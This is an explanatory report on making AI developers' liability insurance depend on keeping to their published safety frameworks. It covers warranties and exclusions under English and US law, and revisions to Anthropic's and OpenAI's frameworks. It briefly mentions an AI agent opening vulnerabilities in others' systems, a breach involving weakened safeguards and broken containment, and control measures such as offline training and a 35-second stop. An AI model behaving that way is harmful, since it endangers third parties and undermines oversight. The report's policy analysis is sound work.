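# Insurance Conditions Tied to AI Developers' Safety Policies

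## Insurance, AI safety frameworks and the proposal to link them

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Several of them publish a safety framework, a policy setting out which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and which safeguards it will apply. A company can rewrite its own framework, so one proposal would use insurance to hold developers to what they have published. The insurer would make cover, or its price, depend on the developer keeping to its framework, and a developer that weakened the framework would lose cover or pay more for it. In stronger versions, the law would also require developers to have such insurance in order to operate, just as it requires nuclear plants and oil tankers to be insured.

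### How liability insurance works

In a liability insurance contract, the buyer, known as the insured, pays a premium, and the insurer promises to pay damages that the insured comes to owe for harm to other people. NAIC's *Glossary of Insurance Terms*, from the association of US state insurance regulators, describes the premium as a charge "reflecting expectation of loss", so it rises with the expected likelihood and size of claims. The insured normally pays the first part of any loss, usually called the deductible or retention. The limit is the most the insurer will pay. Suppose a developer has a policy with a limit of $50 million above a retention of $5 million. If a court awards $30 million against it, the developer pays $5 million and the insurer pays $25 million. If the award is $80 million, the insurer pays $50 million and the developer owes the remaining $30 million, including the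 retention.

Insurance policies often set two limits, one for each claim and a larger one, the aggregate, for the whole policy period. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), Trout, who works for an AI insurance start-up, describes a technology company with a limit of $5 million per claim. A data breach affects 100,000 customers, who file 50 lawsuits, but the insurer owes no more than $5 million because all the lawsuits arose from a single error. A flaw in a widely used AI model could well produce many claims from a single error in the same way.

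Insurers write commercial liability cover year to year, as law professor Gabriel Weil notes in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026), so they can reconsider a client at each renewal. An occurrence policy covers injury or damage that happens within the policy period, whenever the victim sues. The New York Appellate Division calls this the traditional form in *Segal Co. v Certain Underwriters at Lloyd's, London*. The *New York Codes, Rules and Regulations* define a claims-made policy as one under which the claim must first be made during the policy period or an agreed extension. The injury may have happened earlier, as long as it came after a cut-off called the retroactive date. NAIC uses a narrower definition, under which both the event and the claim must fall within the policy period.

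If a model causes damage in 2027 and the developer is sued over it in 2029, the 2027 insurer pays under an occurrence policy. Under claims-made cover, as New York defines it, the 2029 insurer pays if its policy's retroactive date is early enough. The type of cover affects how much power an insurer has over a developer's conduct. A claims-made insurer that refuses to renew also removes cover for past harm not yet claimed, unless the developer has secured an extension, while an occurrence insurer can only refuse to cover future harm.

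An insurer usually has a reinsurer, a company that insures insurers. The reinsurer may take a fixed share of premiums and losses, or it may pay only the part of a loss above a stated amount. Reinsurance lets an insurer sell larger limits than its own capital could support. But a firm that has never dealt with the developer may then have a say in decisions about AI risk. If reinsurers will not take a risk, the insurer has to carry it alone or write an exclusion, a term that removes a kind of loss from cover.

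### The policies a frontier developer buys

Four kinds of insurance policy matter for a frontier AI developer, and each covers a different type of lawsuit.

General liability insurance covers bodily injury and damage to physical property. Trout expects it to apply if, for example, an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself) is part of a physical product that injures someone. Technology errors and omissions insurance (tech E&O) pays when a client sues because a negligently built product gave wrong information, put a bug into code or made a financial transaction in breach of contract. Some policies also cover intellectual property infringement. Cyber insurance pays mainly for the consequences of security breaches. Trout says cyber policies rarely cover cases where a developer's agent has opened a vulnerability in someone else's system, though some might. Business customers commonly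 require a developer to have general liability and cyber insurance before they will do business with it.

Directors' and officers' insurance protects the individuals who run the company. It pays when someone sues them over how they did their jobs. Investors who blamed a board for neglecting safety might bring such a suit.

Few of these policies mention AI. Trout reports that insurance brokers have generally expected them to pay for the AI losses seen so far, and courts tend to side with the policyholder where the wording is ambiguous. Cover that exists only because an older policy does not exclude a new risk is called silent cover, and it is shrinking. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) cites an April 2026 report that US state insurance commissioners were approving more than 80 percent of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related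 damage from corporate policies.

### What a safety framework promises

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework are two well-known safety frameworks. In such a framework, the developer typically names a dangerous capability, such as giving real help to someone who wants to build a biological weapon, and describes how it will test models for it. The developer then commits to particular safeguards, such as tighter security or limits on release, if the tests find that capability.

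Developers can amend their own safety promises, and they have done so. There can be good reasons for this, since tests go out of date and a company may learn that a safeguard does little good. But developers are mostly under pressure to weaken their promises. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) describes a race for a market that could be worth hundreds of billions or trillions of dollars, in which companies have strong reasons to put capability ahead of safety. A developer may be less willing to keep a promise when a rival is about to release a better model. Disclosure laws help outsiders follow what happens. Trout cites California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which requires major AI companies to report their safeguards to the government. However, a duty to report safeguards does not determine how strong they have to be.

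### The argument for linking them

An adherence condition is any policy term that makes cover or its price depend on whether the insured follows stated safety practices. Insurers have long used such terms. Weil mentions aviation insurers, who condition cover on the aircraft's airworthiness and the pilot's qualifications.

1. A developer weakens its framework, perhaps by dropping a test or releasing models with fewer safeguards, and the losses it can expect to cause go up.
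2. The insurer sees the change.
3. The insurer raises the premium, narrows the cover or withdraws it.
4. The developer foresees this cost while it is still considering the change, and keeps its word.

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) sets out the economics behind these steps. It models a party that can spend an amount *x* on care, which lowers the probability *p(x)* of an accident causing a loss *L*. The best level of care for society minimises *x + p(x)L*. At that point, one more dollar of care saves exactly one dollar of expected loss. If the party is strictly liable (it owes damages whether or not it was careless) and insures in full with an insurer that can observe *x* and charges the fair premium, *p(x)L*, its total bill is also *x + p(x)L*. Minimising its own bill therefore leads the party to choose the level of care that is best for society.

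In a hypothetical case, a safeguard costs a developer $20 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $1 billion insured loss from 5 percent to 2 percent, so the expected yearly loss falls from $50 million to $20 million. If the premium follows the expected loss, abandoning the safeguard saves $20 million but adds $30 million to the premium, so the developer keeps the safeguard. If the premium doesn't change, abandoning the safeguard saves the developer $20 million a year.

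Existing proposals come close to tying insurance to a developer's own safety framework. Weil wants the law to require developers to carry liability insurance and to leave insurers free to make continued cover conditional on safety fixes. He says insurers should reassess a client after changes such as a new frontier training run, a decision to publish a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model, which anyone could then run), or capabilities beyond those already evaluated. A rewritten safety framework would be a natural addition to that list. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, an essay on the OECD's AI site, proposes that insurers demand sound risk management before granting full cover, but it focuses on businesses that use AI. Tying cover to the developer's own published promises would save the insurer from writing a safety standard from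 scratch, but the developer could publish a vaguer framework in the first place.

Deposits, fines and licensing can also make it expensive for a developer to break its safety commitments. A developer could place a deposit with a trustee and forfeit it on breaking the framework, whether or not anyone came to harm. The parties could set the sum at whatever level seemed likely to deter a breach. A fine requires a law against the conduct and an authority able to prove the breach. A licence is the state's permission to operate, and a developer that loses it must stop. A developer that breaches an adherence condition may lawfully carry on, but with less protection or at a higher price, and the size of that penalty depends on what the insurer expects to pay in claims. If insurance is compulsory, however, losing the policy also means losing the right to operate. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk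 Tradeable* raises the possibility that regulators would license a frontier developer only if it maintained a minimum level of cover through catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose their money if a defined disaster occurs.

### Four assumptions

The argument holds only if the insurer covers the risk, can observe the change, and chooses to act on what it observes, and if the resulting cost matters to the developer. Any of these conditions could fail.

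An insurer has no financial reason to care about losses it will never pay. Trout thinks existing policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts, nuclear or radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure, which make up a good part of what safety frameworks cover. Even without an exclusion, the policy limit makes the premium less sensitive to catastrophic risk. Suppose a weaker framework adds one percentage point to the chance of a $10 billion catastrophe. The expected harm rises by $100 million, but an insurer with a $50 million limit expects to pay only $500,000 more, and that is roughly all it has reason to add to the premium. Weil concedes that extreme risks will barely affect the price, but replies that largely the same precautions prevent ordinary losses and catastrophes. He cites the July 2026 breach involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, where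 the failures were weakened safeguards and broken containment. His argument is plausible for security and monitoring, but less so for a test for biological-weapons knowledge, which may not prevent any everyday claims.

An insurer can easily read a developer's published framework and compare it with last year's, but it is harder to check whether staff ran the promised tests properly. Shavell made the same distinction in 1986, noting that insurers can reward the installation of a safety device if it is inexpensive to check, but may be unable to tell how well a nuclear utility trains its operators. This matters because insurance that pays regardless of conduct weakens the motive to take care (moral hazard). In *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, Shavell (2005) finds that an insurance requirement tends to improve incentives to reduce risk when insurers can observe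 care and to dilute them when they cannot. Cyber insurance offers some ground for optimism, since Trout reports that insurers have moved from relying on annual questionnaires to scanning clients' systems continuously.

An insurer that sees a change may still not act on it. If it raises the price and a competitor does not, it loses the client. It may also find it simpler to base premiums on company size and scale of deployment, which ignores precautions. The early history of cyber insurance gives reason for caution. In October 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security convened experts to discuss how to enlarge that market, in the hope that insurers would make good security practice a condition of cover. *The Unfulfilled Promise of the Cyber Insurance Industry*, published by Lawfare, a site on law and national security, recounts this history. The hope was perhaps premature more than mistaken,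 since cyber insurers now require certain controls, such as multi-factor authentication.

Whether the cost matters depends partly on what the developer could lose without insurance. A party is judgment-proof when it has too few assets to pay the damages a court could award. In Shavell's example, someone with $30,000 who causes $100,000 of harm loses $30,000, the same as if the harm had been $30,000. If the accident has a 1 percent chance of happening, full insurance at a fair price costs $1,000, while going uninsured costs $300 on average. The other $700 of the premium would protect victims without benefiting the person paying it. Such a party may reasonably buy little or no cover, and the threat to withdraw cover then has no force.

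Frontier developers are far richer than this, although the harms in question are also larger. Trout assumes that commercial insurers could cover at most about $20 billion for one company. Using company figures from mid-2025, he thought that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon were very unlikely to be judgment-proof (unable to pay the damages they owe) at that level, that the smaller start-ups probably were, and that OpenAI was hard to classify. A large company can also insure itself through a captive, an insurer that it owns. A legal requirement to buy cover from an independent insurer would stop developers from relying on a captive or on their inability to pay, but the premium would still have to be significant compared with the rewards of leading the industry. Trout guesses that the heads of OpenAI and xAI would not behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in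 cash against a major accident.

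## Warranties, conditions and exclusions, and what a breach does to cover

An insurer that wants a developer to keep to its safety framework has to write that requirement into the policy, and the legal form it chooses largely determines what the developer loses by breaking the requirement. For example, a developer might promise to run a programme throughout the policy year that tests new models before release for the ability to carry out cyberattacks. The insurer could write this promise as a warranty, a condition precedent, an ordinary condition or an exclusion.

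### Four forms for one promise

A warranty is a promise by the insured that it will or will not do a particular thing, that it will fulfil some condition, or that some fact is true. This definition comes from section 33 of the Marine Insurance Act 1906, and judges developed much the same rules for other kinds of insurance. In general contract law a warranty is a minor term, but the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission, the United Kingdom's law reform bodies, have pointed out that in insurance it is a particularly important one and that breaking it may have harsh consequences for the policyholder.

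A condition precedent makes the insurer's liability depend on something the insured must do. It can apply to the whole policy, so that cover never starts if the developer has no testing programme. It can also apply to individual claims, so that the insurer need not pay for harm from a model unless the developer submitted that model's test results.

An ordinary condition is much weaker. *Retreat of Continuing Warranties?* (1997), an article in a Singapore law journal, explains that if the policyholder breaks one, the insurer must still pay the claim and can only seek damages. To recover damages from an AI developer, the insurer would have to prove what the breach had cost it.

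An exclusion removes certain losses from cover without requiring the developer to promise anything. For example, the insurer might exclude any loss arising from a model that the developer released without testing. The developer would be free to skip the tests, but it would have no cover for harm that the untested model caused. The rest of the policy would remain in force.

To decide whether a term is a warranty, a condition or an exclusion, a court tries to work out what the parties intended, so the term's label does not settle the question. The textbook *Marine Cargo Insurance* notes that marine policies use the phrase "warranted free of" to introduce an exclusion.

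The burden of proof is similar across the four forms. The developer has to show that its loss falls within the policy, and the insurer generally has to prove that the developer broke its promise or that an exclusion applies. Calling the promise a condition precedent does not shift the insurer's burden to the developer, according to English authority quoted in legalguide.ie's *Insurance Policies I*. But the developer holds the test records, so the insurer would be wise to reserve a right to inspect them in case it has to prove a breach.

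### The strict rule

English judges long enforced warranties to the letter. In *De Hahn v Hartley* (1786), the insured warranted that a ship had sailed from Liverpool with 50 hands. It had sailed with 46, taken on six more at Anglesey very early in the voyage, and had 52 aboard from then until its capture. The insurer owed nothing, although the brief shortage had nothing to do with the capture. *Retreat of Continuing Warranties?* quotes Lord Mansfield as saying of a warranty that "the contract does not exist unless it be literally complied with".

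The same judge was more forgiving of statements outside the written policy. In *Pawson v Watson*, the insured had told the insurer that a ship carried twelve guns and twenty men. It carried nine guns, six swivel guns, sixteen men and nine boys. Lord Mansfield treated the statement as a representation, which has to be true only in substance, and the insurer had to pay because the ship was, if anything, a safer risk than described. A developer that replaced one hacking test with a better one would probably keep its cover under *Pawson*, but would lose all of it under *De Hahn* if it had warranted the original test.

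Parliament put the strict rule into the 1906 Act. Section 33 required exact compliance with a warranty, whether or not it mattered to the risk. A breach released the insurer from liability from that date, but not from claims that had already arisen. Under section 34, the insured could not rely on having fixed the breach before the loss, though the insurer could waive the breach. The breach did not have to be connected to the loss. *The Law of Insurance Warranties*, a comparative textbook, cites *Hibbert v Pigou*, in which a shipowner warranted that the ship would sail in convoy. It sailed alone and sank in a storm, and the underwriters did not have to pay.

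In 1991 the House of Lords confirmed in *Bank of Nova Scotia v Hellenic Mutual War Risks Association (Bermuda) Ltd* (*The Good Luck*) that a breach of warranty ended cover automatically, without any decision by the insurer. The owner of the *Good Luck* had sent the ship into a part of the Arabian Gulf that its insurer had prohibited, and it became a total loss. A bank with a mortgage on the ship then lent the owner more money, because the insurer had not promptly told the bank that cover had ended.

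The Law Commissions traced these rules to a time when the insured knew its business and the insurer did not, and when the law sought to protect a young insurance industry from exploitation. That reasoning arguably suits AI insurance better than it suits most modern insurance, since a frontier developer knows far more about its models than any underwriter does. But under the strict rule, a developer that stopped running the tests it had promised could not restore its cover by resuming them, so the insurance would give it no reason to resume them for the rest of the policy year.

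### The Insurance Act 2015

For contracts made since August 2016, the United Kingdom has replaced the strict rule. Under section 10 of the *Insurance Act 2015*, a breach of warranty only suspends cover. The insurer does not have to pay for a loss that occurs between the breach and its remedy, or for a loss "attributable to something happening" in that period. Cover resumes for later events once the breach ends.

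Section 11 adds a second protection. It applies to terms that tend to reduce the risk of a particular kind of loss, or of loss at a particular place or time. An insurer cannot rely on a breach of such a term if the insured shows that the breach could not have increased the risk of the loss that actually occurred, in the circumstances in which it occurred. In an example from the official explanatory notes to the *Insurance Act 2015*, the insurer should pay for a flood even though the property owner failed to fit the required type of window lock.

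The insured bears the demanding burden of ruling out any increase in the risk, and the insurer does not have to show that the breach caused the loss. According to the notes, section 11 can also apply to conditions precedent and exclusions, so an insurer cannot avoid it just by relabelling a warranty. It does not apply to terms that define the risk as a whole, such as a ban on using an insured vehicle commercially. An insurer could argue that a promise to follow an entire safety framework is such a term, though the argument would be weaker for a promise to run one named test.

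A business and its insurer can still agree to a harsher rule than those in sections 10 and 11, provided the insurer words it clearly and draws the insured's attention to it before they sign. A UK insurer could therefore ask a frontier developer to accept the old rule.

### New York and other American states

Under section 3106 of New York's Insurance Law, *Warranty defined; effect of breach*, a breach of warranty defeats a claim only if it "materially increases the risk of loss, damage or injury within the coverage". The section defines a warranty to include any provision that makes cover depend on a fact that tends to lower the risk, so a condition precedent requiring safety tests would usually count as one. If the policy specifies distinct kinds of loss, the breach affects cover only for the kind to which the warranty relates and whose risk the breach materially increased. As early as 1906,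 in *Donley v. Glens Falls Ins. Co*, Judge Vann of New York's highest court regarded it as settled that a breach concerning one separately insured class of property left the others covered.

New York judges have applied the materiality test to ordinary safety precautions. In a case reported by FindLaw, a building's owner had warranted that it would keep the premises locked, but squatters were living there. The insurer won after presenting evidence of both the breach and a material increase in risk. Another New York court held that an insurer could rely on a missing smoke detector only if its absence was material. A café that had not set its alarm lost its cover, the Commercial Division Blog (2015) reported. An insurer would have a good case that an AI developer's decision to drop all tests for hacking ability was material, but a poor one if the developer had only filed a test report a week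 late.

Other states have different rules. In Nebraska, for example, a breach releases the insurer only if it still existed at the time of the loss and contributed to the loss. The value of the same warranty to a developer's insurer may therefore depend on which state's law governs the policy.

*Great Lakes Insurance v Raiders Retreat Realty* concerned that question. Raiders, a Pennsylvania company, owned a yacht that ran aground near Fort Lauderdale in June 2019. Great Lakes refused to pay because Raiders had not had the yacht's fire-extinguishing equipment recertified or inspected on time, although fire played no part in the damage. The policy specified New York law, but Raiders brought counterclaims under Pennsylvania law, including one for bad faith by the insurer. The parties then disputed whether Pennsylvania's public policy could override the choice of New York law.

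In February 2024 the US Supreme Court held unanimously that choice-of-law clauses in maritime contracts are presumptively enforceable, and it declined to make an exception for state public policy, as the Transnational Litigation Blog's *U.S. Supreme Court Decides Great Lakes* explains. The justices did not decide whether the missing certificate released the insurer. The case went back to the trial court, where Judge Brody (2024) found in *Great Lakes Insurance SE v. Raiders Retreat Realty Co., LLC* that Raiders had breached an express warranty.

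The choice of New York law mattered because section 3106 does not apply to marine warranties, so the strict rule still applies to yacht policies there. A developer's liability policy is not marine insurance, and the Supreme Court's ruling does not govern it. But most commercial policies can name the law that applies to them, and that law can affect what happens after a breach. A developer that negotiates the wording of a testing warranty but ignores the choice-of-law clause may therefore leave some of the consequences of a breach unsettled.

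### A dropped test, worked through

Suppose a policy covers two kinds of loss, clients' financial losses and damage from security breaches, and the developer has warranted that it will keep its hacking tests running all year. It stops the testing programme in March. In April a client sues over wrong figures produced by an older model, which the developer had tested fully before release. In May the developer releases a new model without testing it, and in June it restarts the programme. In July criminals use the May model to break into a hospital's network, and the hospital sues the developer. Assume that the developer is liable for both losses and that no other policy term bars cover.

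| Governing rule | April: wrong figures from an older, tested model | July: break-in using the untested May model |
|---|---|---|
| Strict rule, as in the 1906 Act | Insurer does not pay | Insurer does not pay |
| Insurance Act 2015 | Insurer pays | Insurer does not pay, unless the developer proves that the missing tests could not have increased the risk |
| New York, section 3106 | Insurer pays | Insurer probably does not pay |
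| Nebraska | Insurer pays | Insurer probably pays |

Under the strict rule, the insurer's liability ended in March, and restarting the tests in June did not restore it. An unrelated claim in August would fail as well.

Under section 10 of the *Insurance Act 2015* alone, the insurer could refuse the April claim because cover was suspended at the time. Section 11 prevents that, because skipping hacking tests on new models could not have made an older model produce wrong figures. The July loss is harder, since the developer had restarted its programme by then. Section 10 still applies, however, because the loss is attributable to the release in May, when cover was suspended. According to the explanatory notes, Parliament chose the "attributable" wording for this situation. To recover, the developer would have to prove that skipping the tests could not have increased the risk of the break-in,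 perhaps because they were designed to detect entirely different abilities.

In New York, the answer for April depends on how the insurer drafted the policy. The developer benefits because the policy separates clients' financial losses from security breaches, and the hacking tests relate only to security. If the policy covered all harm from the developer's products as a single kind of loss, the insurer could argue that dropping the tests had materially increased the risk of that loss, and so refuse an unrelated claim. In July, the insurer would have to show that releasing an untested model materially increased the risk of a security breach, which should not be difficult. In Nebraska, by contrast, the developer could answer that its breach of the policy had ended in June.

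The wording of the warranty also matters. Suppose the developer had warranted only that it would test each model before release, not that it would keep a programme running. It would then breach the warranty only in May, so the insurer would owe the April claim even under the strict rule. Restarting the programme in June would not remedy the breach, because the time for testing the May model would have passed. Under the 2015 Act, a missed deadline of this kind is remedied once the risk becomes essentially what the parties originally had in mind. Testing the May model late and finding it safe might achieve that, but finding a dangerous ability and leaving the model on sale presumably would not.

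With an ordinary condition, the insurer would instead pay both claims and could then seek damages from the developer for the July loss. With an exclusion for untested models, the insurer would pay in April and normally refuse in July, and the developer's other cover would continue. The exclusion comes close to what the safety promise is meant to achieve, because the developer bears the cost of the risk it created and everything else stays insured. It is difficult, however, to draft an exclusion that goes no further than that.

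### Cottage Health's security controls

A dispute between Cottage Health System, a Californian hospital network, and its insurer Columbia Casualty, part of the CNA group, shows how broadly such an exclusion can apply. Cottage had a cyber policy with a limit of $10 million. According to Columbia Casualty Company's *Complaint for Declaratory Judgment, Rescission and Reimbursement of Defense and Settlement Payments* (2016), the confidential records of about 32,500 patients became available on the internet in late 2013. Columbia alleged that Cottage's server settings let anonymous users in. In its policy application, Cottage had said that it replaced factory default settings, installed security patches within 30 days and reviewed its exposure to threats at least yearly.

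The policy turned those answers into obligations. An exclusion removed cover for any loss "in any way involving" a failure to "continuously implement" the controls that Cottage had described. In a separate clause, Cottage warranted, as a condition precedent to cover, that it would maintain the same controls. Columbia relied on both clauses and also sought to rescind the whole policy, arguing that the answers had been false from the start. Rescission is a separate remedy with its own rules.

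*New Case Highlights Deep Hole in Cyber Insurance Policies*, by the law firm Farella Braun + Martel, calls terms like this "Mistake Exclusions". The firm had hoped that brokers would get them removed or narrowed as the market matured. Its objection is strong, because companies buy liability insurance largely to cover their own carelessness, and much carelessness consists of failing to do something the company has said it does. A developer whose safety framework promised dozens of practices could lose cover for almost any serious accident, because the insurer would probably find one the developer had failed to follow.

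The exclusion in Cottage's policy did not apply if an employee had bypassed a control negligently, or intentionally but without Cottage's authority. It also did not apply if Cottage had replaced a control with one at least as effective. An AI policy could well copy the replacement term. This would let a developer update its tests without asking permission each time, and would restore some of the tolerance that Lord Mansfield showed in *Pawson*. But it could also lead to disputes, since experts may disagree on whether one test of a model is as effective as another.

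No court appears to have ruled on whether Columbia could enforce the exclusion, so the case is evidence of little more than what an insurer will write into a policy and sue over. Winston & Strawn's *Court Enforces ADR Provision* reports that Columbia first sued in May 2015 and that the judge dismissed the case that July because the policy required the parties to try mediation or arbitration first. Mediation failed in February 2016, and Columbia sued again that May.

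AI companies now face similar policy wording. In Help Net Security's *When AI quietly breaks things, who pays?*, the interviewer notes that underwriters are asking for evaluation results, bias-testing records and model cards (documents describing a model's properties). If the policy incorporates a company's answers, the insurer may be able to treat them as strict warranties. David Halbreich, the policyholders' lawyer being interviewed, advises companies to insist that only material misstatements made knowingly or with intent count against them. In the United Kingdom, section 9 of the 2015 Act already stops an insurer from turning the answers in a business's application into warranties wholesale, although the insurer can still write specific warranties into the policy.

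### Victims when cover fails

Each of these terms penalizes the developer by withholding money that would otherwise go to the people it harmed. The hospital in the July example had no say in whether the developer ran its tests. It loses nothing if the developer can pay the damages itself, but otherwise it goes unpaid because the developer broke a promise. This objection is most serious for the accidents that matter most, because a breach of a safety framework is most likely to defeat cover when it made the harm more likely.

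One reply is to require the insurer to pay the victim regardless of what the developer did, and let it recover the money from the developer if the developer broke its promise. Columbia did something like this voluntarily. It paid $4.125 million to settle the patients' lawsuit, plus more than $1 million in legal and other costs, while reserving the right to demand all of it back from Cottage. Cottage's computing contractor, which Columbia thought partly responsible, apparently had neither the assets nor the insurance to contribute, so if Columbia had refused to pay, the patients would have had to rely on Cottage's own money.

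To see the effect on incentives, suppose the hospital and other victims win $500 million from the developer, which has $100 million in assets and has broken its testing warranty. The policy limit is high enough to cover the whole award.

- If the insurer can refuse to pay, the victims get $100 million and the insurer pays nothing.
- If the insurer must pay and then recover what it can, the victims get the full $500 million and the insurer is left $400 million out of pocket.

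The developer loses its $100 million either way, so protecting the victims does not weaken its reason to keep testing. It also gives the insurer a much stronger reason to check in March whether the tests are still running, because the insurer stands to lose $400 million even if it discovers a breach after the accident. If the insurer could refuse to pay, discovering the breach then would save it money, so it would have less reason to look beforehand.

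This arrangement is much worse for the insurer. It would guarantee the developer's solvency as well as cover its accidents, and its right of recovery would be worth least after the largest losses. The insurer would probably charge more, ask the developer for collateral or offer a lower limit, and it might decline to sell the policy. Few insurers would offer such terms voluntarily, so a legislature would probably have to impose them, as some already have for oil tankers.

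## What would count as weakening a safety framework

An insurer that makes cover depend on a developer's safety framework needs a benchmark for judging the developer's conduct. It could use the framework's text on the day the insurance policy began, the text as the developer later amends it, a standard written by someone else, or evidence of how the developer tests and protects its models. The choice matters because developers revise these frameworks often. A one-year insurance policy starting on 1 January 2026 would have begun under version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, and Anthropic had issued five more versions by 8 July.

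### Three revisions

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic committed in early versions of its policy to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next capability level. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force from 24 February 2026, made that promise depend on competitors. If Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no rival is close to one, it will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. This promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic also promises to delay if every rival at the frontier has strong safety measures that Anthropic has not yet matched.

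Anthropic (2026) said it made the change because tests often could not show whether a model had passed a danger threshold, governments had moved slowly, and a single company might be unable to implement the strictest safeguards. In the new policy, it also argues that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. In exchange, version 3.0 added regular public reports on risk, with outside review in some circumstances. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thought Anthropic was "basically giving up on hard commitments", but preferred that to breaking them silently.

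When OpenAI updated its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it said it "may adjust our requirements" if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risk landscape had really changed. It would also publicly acknowledge the adjustment, assess that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism.

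The third revision is arguably an improvement, although someone comparing the old and new texts would see fewer named tests and half as many full rounds of testing. In October 2024 Anthropic stopped requiring tests specified in advance and instead required a positive case that a model was far enough from a dangerous capability. According to the policy's changelog, fixed tests could miss new risks or be too cautious, and the most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. Anthropic also extended the interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six, because the shorter interval had led teams to test frequently at the expense of testing thoroughly.

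### The text on the day cover began

If an insurance policy holds the developer to the framework as it stood when cover began, later amendments do not release the developer from its original promises. Under such a policy starting in January 2026, when version 2.2 was in force, Anthropic could have published version 3.0 without breaching its terms. It would have put its cover at risk only by doing something version 2.2 prohibited, such as training a model without the required safeguards. An insurer that wanted to respond to the amendment itself would need a separate term, such as a right to reprice the policy after any change to the framework.

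This benchmark would not catch OpenAI's adjustment, because the opening text already permits it. To catch it, the insurer would have to disregard that permission for insurance purposes or require notice before OpenAI used it. The insurer would have good reason to do so, because OpenAI's condition concerns the overall risk of severe harm, while the insurer pays only for harm for which OpenAI is liable. Suppose looser safeguards raise the yearly chance of a $1 billion insured loss from 1 percent to 2 percent. The insurer's expected payout doubles from $10 million to $20 million a year, even if a rival's reckless release has already raised the overall risk so much that OpenAI's change adds little to it. The increase might be smaller if criminals moved to the rival's model, but the insurer could not assume that they would.

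Anthropic's case for version 3.0 has the same gap. It is based on risk to society as a whole, which may be a sound reason to change a safety policy but doesn't mean the insurer should charge the same premium.

A fixed text would also penalise the developer for replacing an obsolete test. It protects the insurer only until renewal, so a developer could delay an unpopular revision until the end of the policy year. The developer could also write a vague framework before buying cover. Anthropic acknowledged that it could have defined its higher safety levels so that compliance was easy. It said it had declined because this would undermine the spirit of its safety policy, but a developer with a large premium at stake might choose differently.

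### The text as amended

If the insurance policy tracks each new version of the framework, the developer can modernise its tests without risking its cover, and the insurer can still act when the developer breaks its current rules. But a developer that wants to do less can change those rules first, so the policy would allow all three revisions.

Timing can make such a change look suspicious even when the developer has a reason for it. On 14 May 2025 Anthropic narrowed one of its security standards so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. The standard took effect the same month, when Anthropic activated the safeguards it belonged to. Anthropic wrote in its changelog that the dangers came mainly from large numbers of users getting access to unguarded models, and that the few employees able to steal a model did not significantly affect the risk. That may be right,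 but an insurer using the amended text would have had no say in the change.

Some revisions are hard to classify as weakening or not. In July 2026, version 3.4 of Anthropic's framework revised the threshold for AI that automates AI research. A model does not cross the new threshold if overall AI progress is steady or slowing, even if progress is dramatically faster than it would be without AI tools. Anthropic says the threshold is meant to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement. The revision describes that danger more precisely, but it also lets AI do more of the research before stronger protections are required.

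Anthropic's board must approve changes to the policy in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate governance body. This makes casual rewriting harder. But the company promises only to publish a new version on or before the day it takes effect, so an insurer without its own notice clause might not learn of a revision until that day.

### An outside standard

A developer cannot rewrite an outside standard on its own, and an insurer could apply the same standard to several clients. Two candidates are AIUC-1 and ISO/IEC 42001. AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which is also active in AI insurance. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how organisations manage AI.

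Neither ISO/IEC 42001 nor AIUC-1 was written around a frontier developer's particular promises. ISO/IEC 42001 covers whether an organisation has a working system for managing AI, so a company could probably drop a pledge to pause and keep its certificate. AIUC-1 suits businesses that sell or use AI agents, but many promises in a safety framework concern what a developer does before it has a product to sell.

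A template published by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, comes closer. METR (2025) based it mainly on the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and partly on California law. METR does not consider the template state of the art or believe that it reduces risks to acceptable levels. If an insurer used it as the benchmark, a developer with a more demanding framework could drop every commitment that goes beyond the template and keep its cover.

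Developers could also game an outside standard by certifying only their safest products, choosing a lenient assessor or lobbying for easy requirements. The insurance policy should therefore specify which models and activities the certificate must cover and who may issue it.

### Measured practice

Evidence of what a developer does can reveal changes that don't appear in its written framework. In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team the month before. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. Comparing versions of the Preparedness Framework would not settle the dispute, but an insurer with a right to inspect could ask who was doing the team's work.

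A developer may also act more cautiously than its written policy requires. In November 2026, nine months after dropping its general pledge to pause, Anthropic announced a pause. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* reports that the company postponed pre-training, normally the first stage of building a model, from November to January to improve its protections. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no incident had prompted the decision. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, instead describes a pause in the general release of new advanced models. An insurer would need to know which activity had stopped, since a company can delay a release while continuing to train and use the model internally. One voluntary pause is also weak evidence of what Anthropic would do if a competitor were close behind.

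Some safeguards are easy to measure. In November 2026, OpenAI announced that it trains its most advanced models without an internet connection and can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). An insurer could check the 35-second limit by requesting a drill and timing it.

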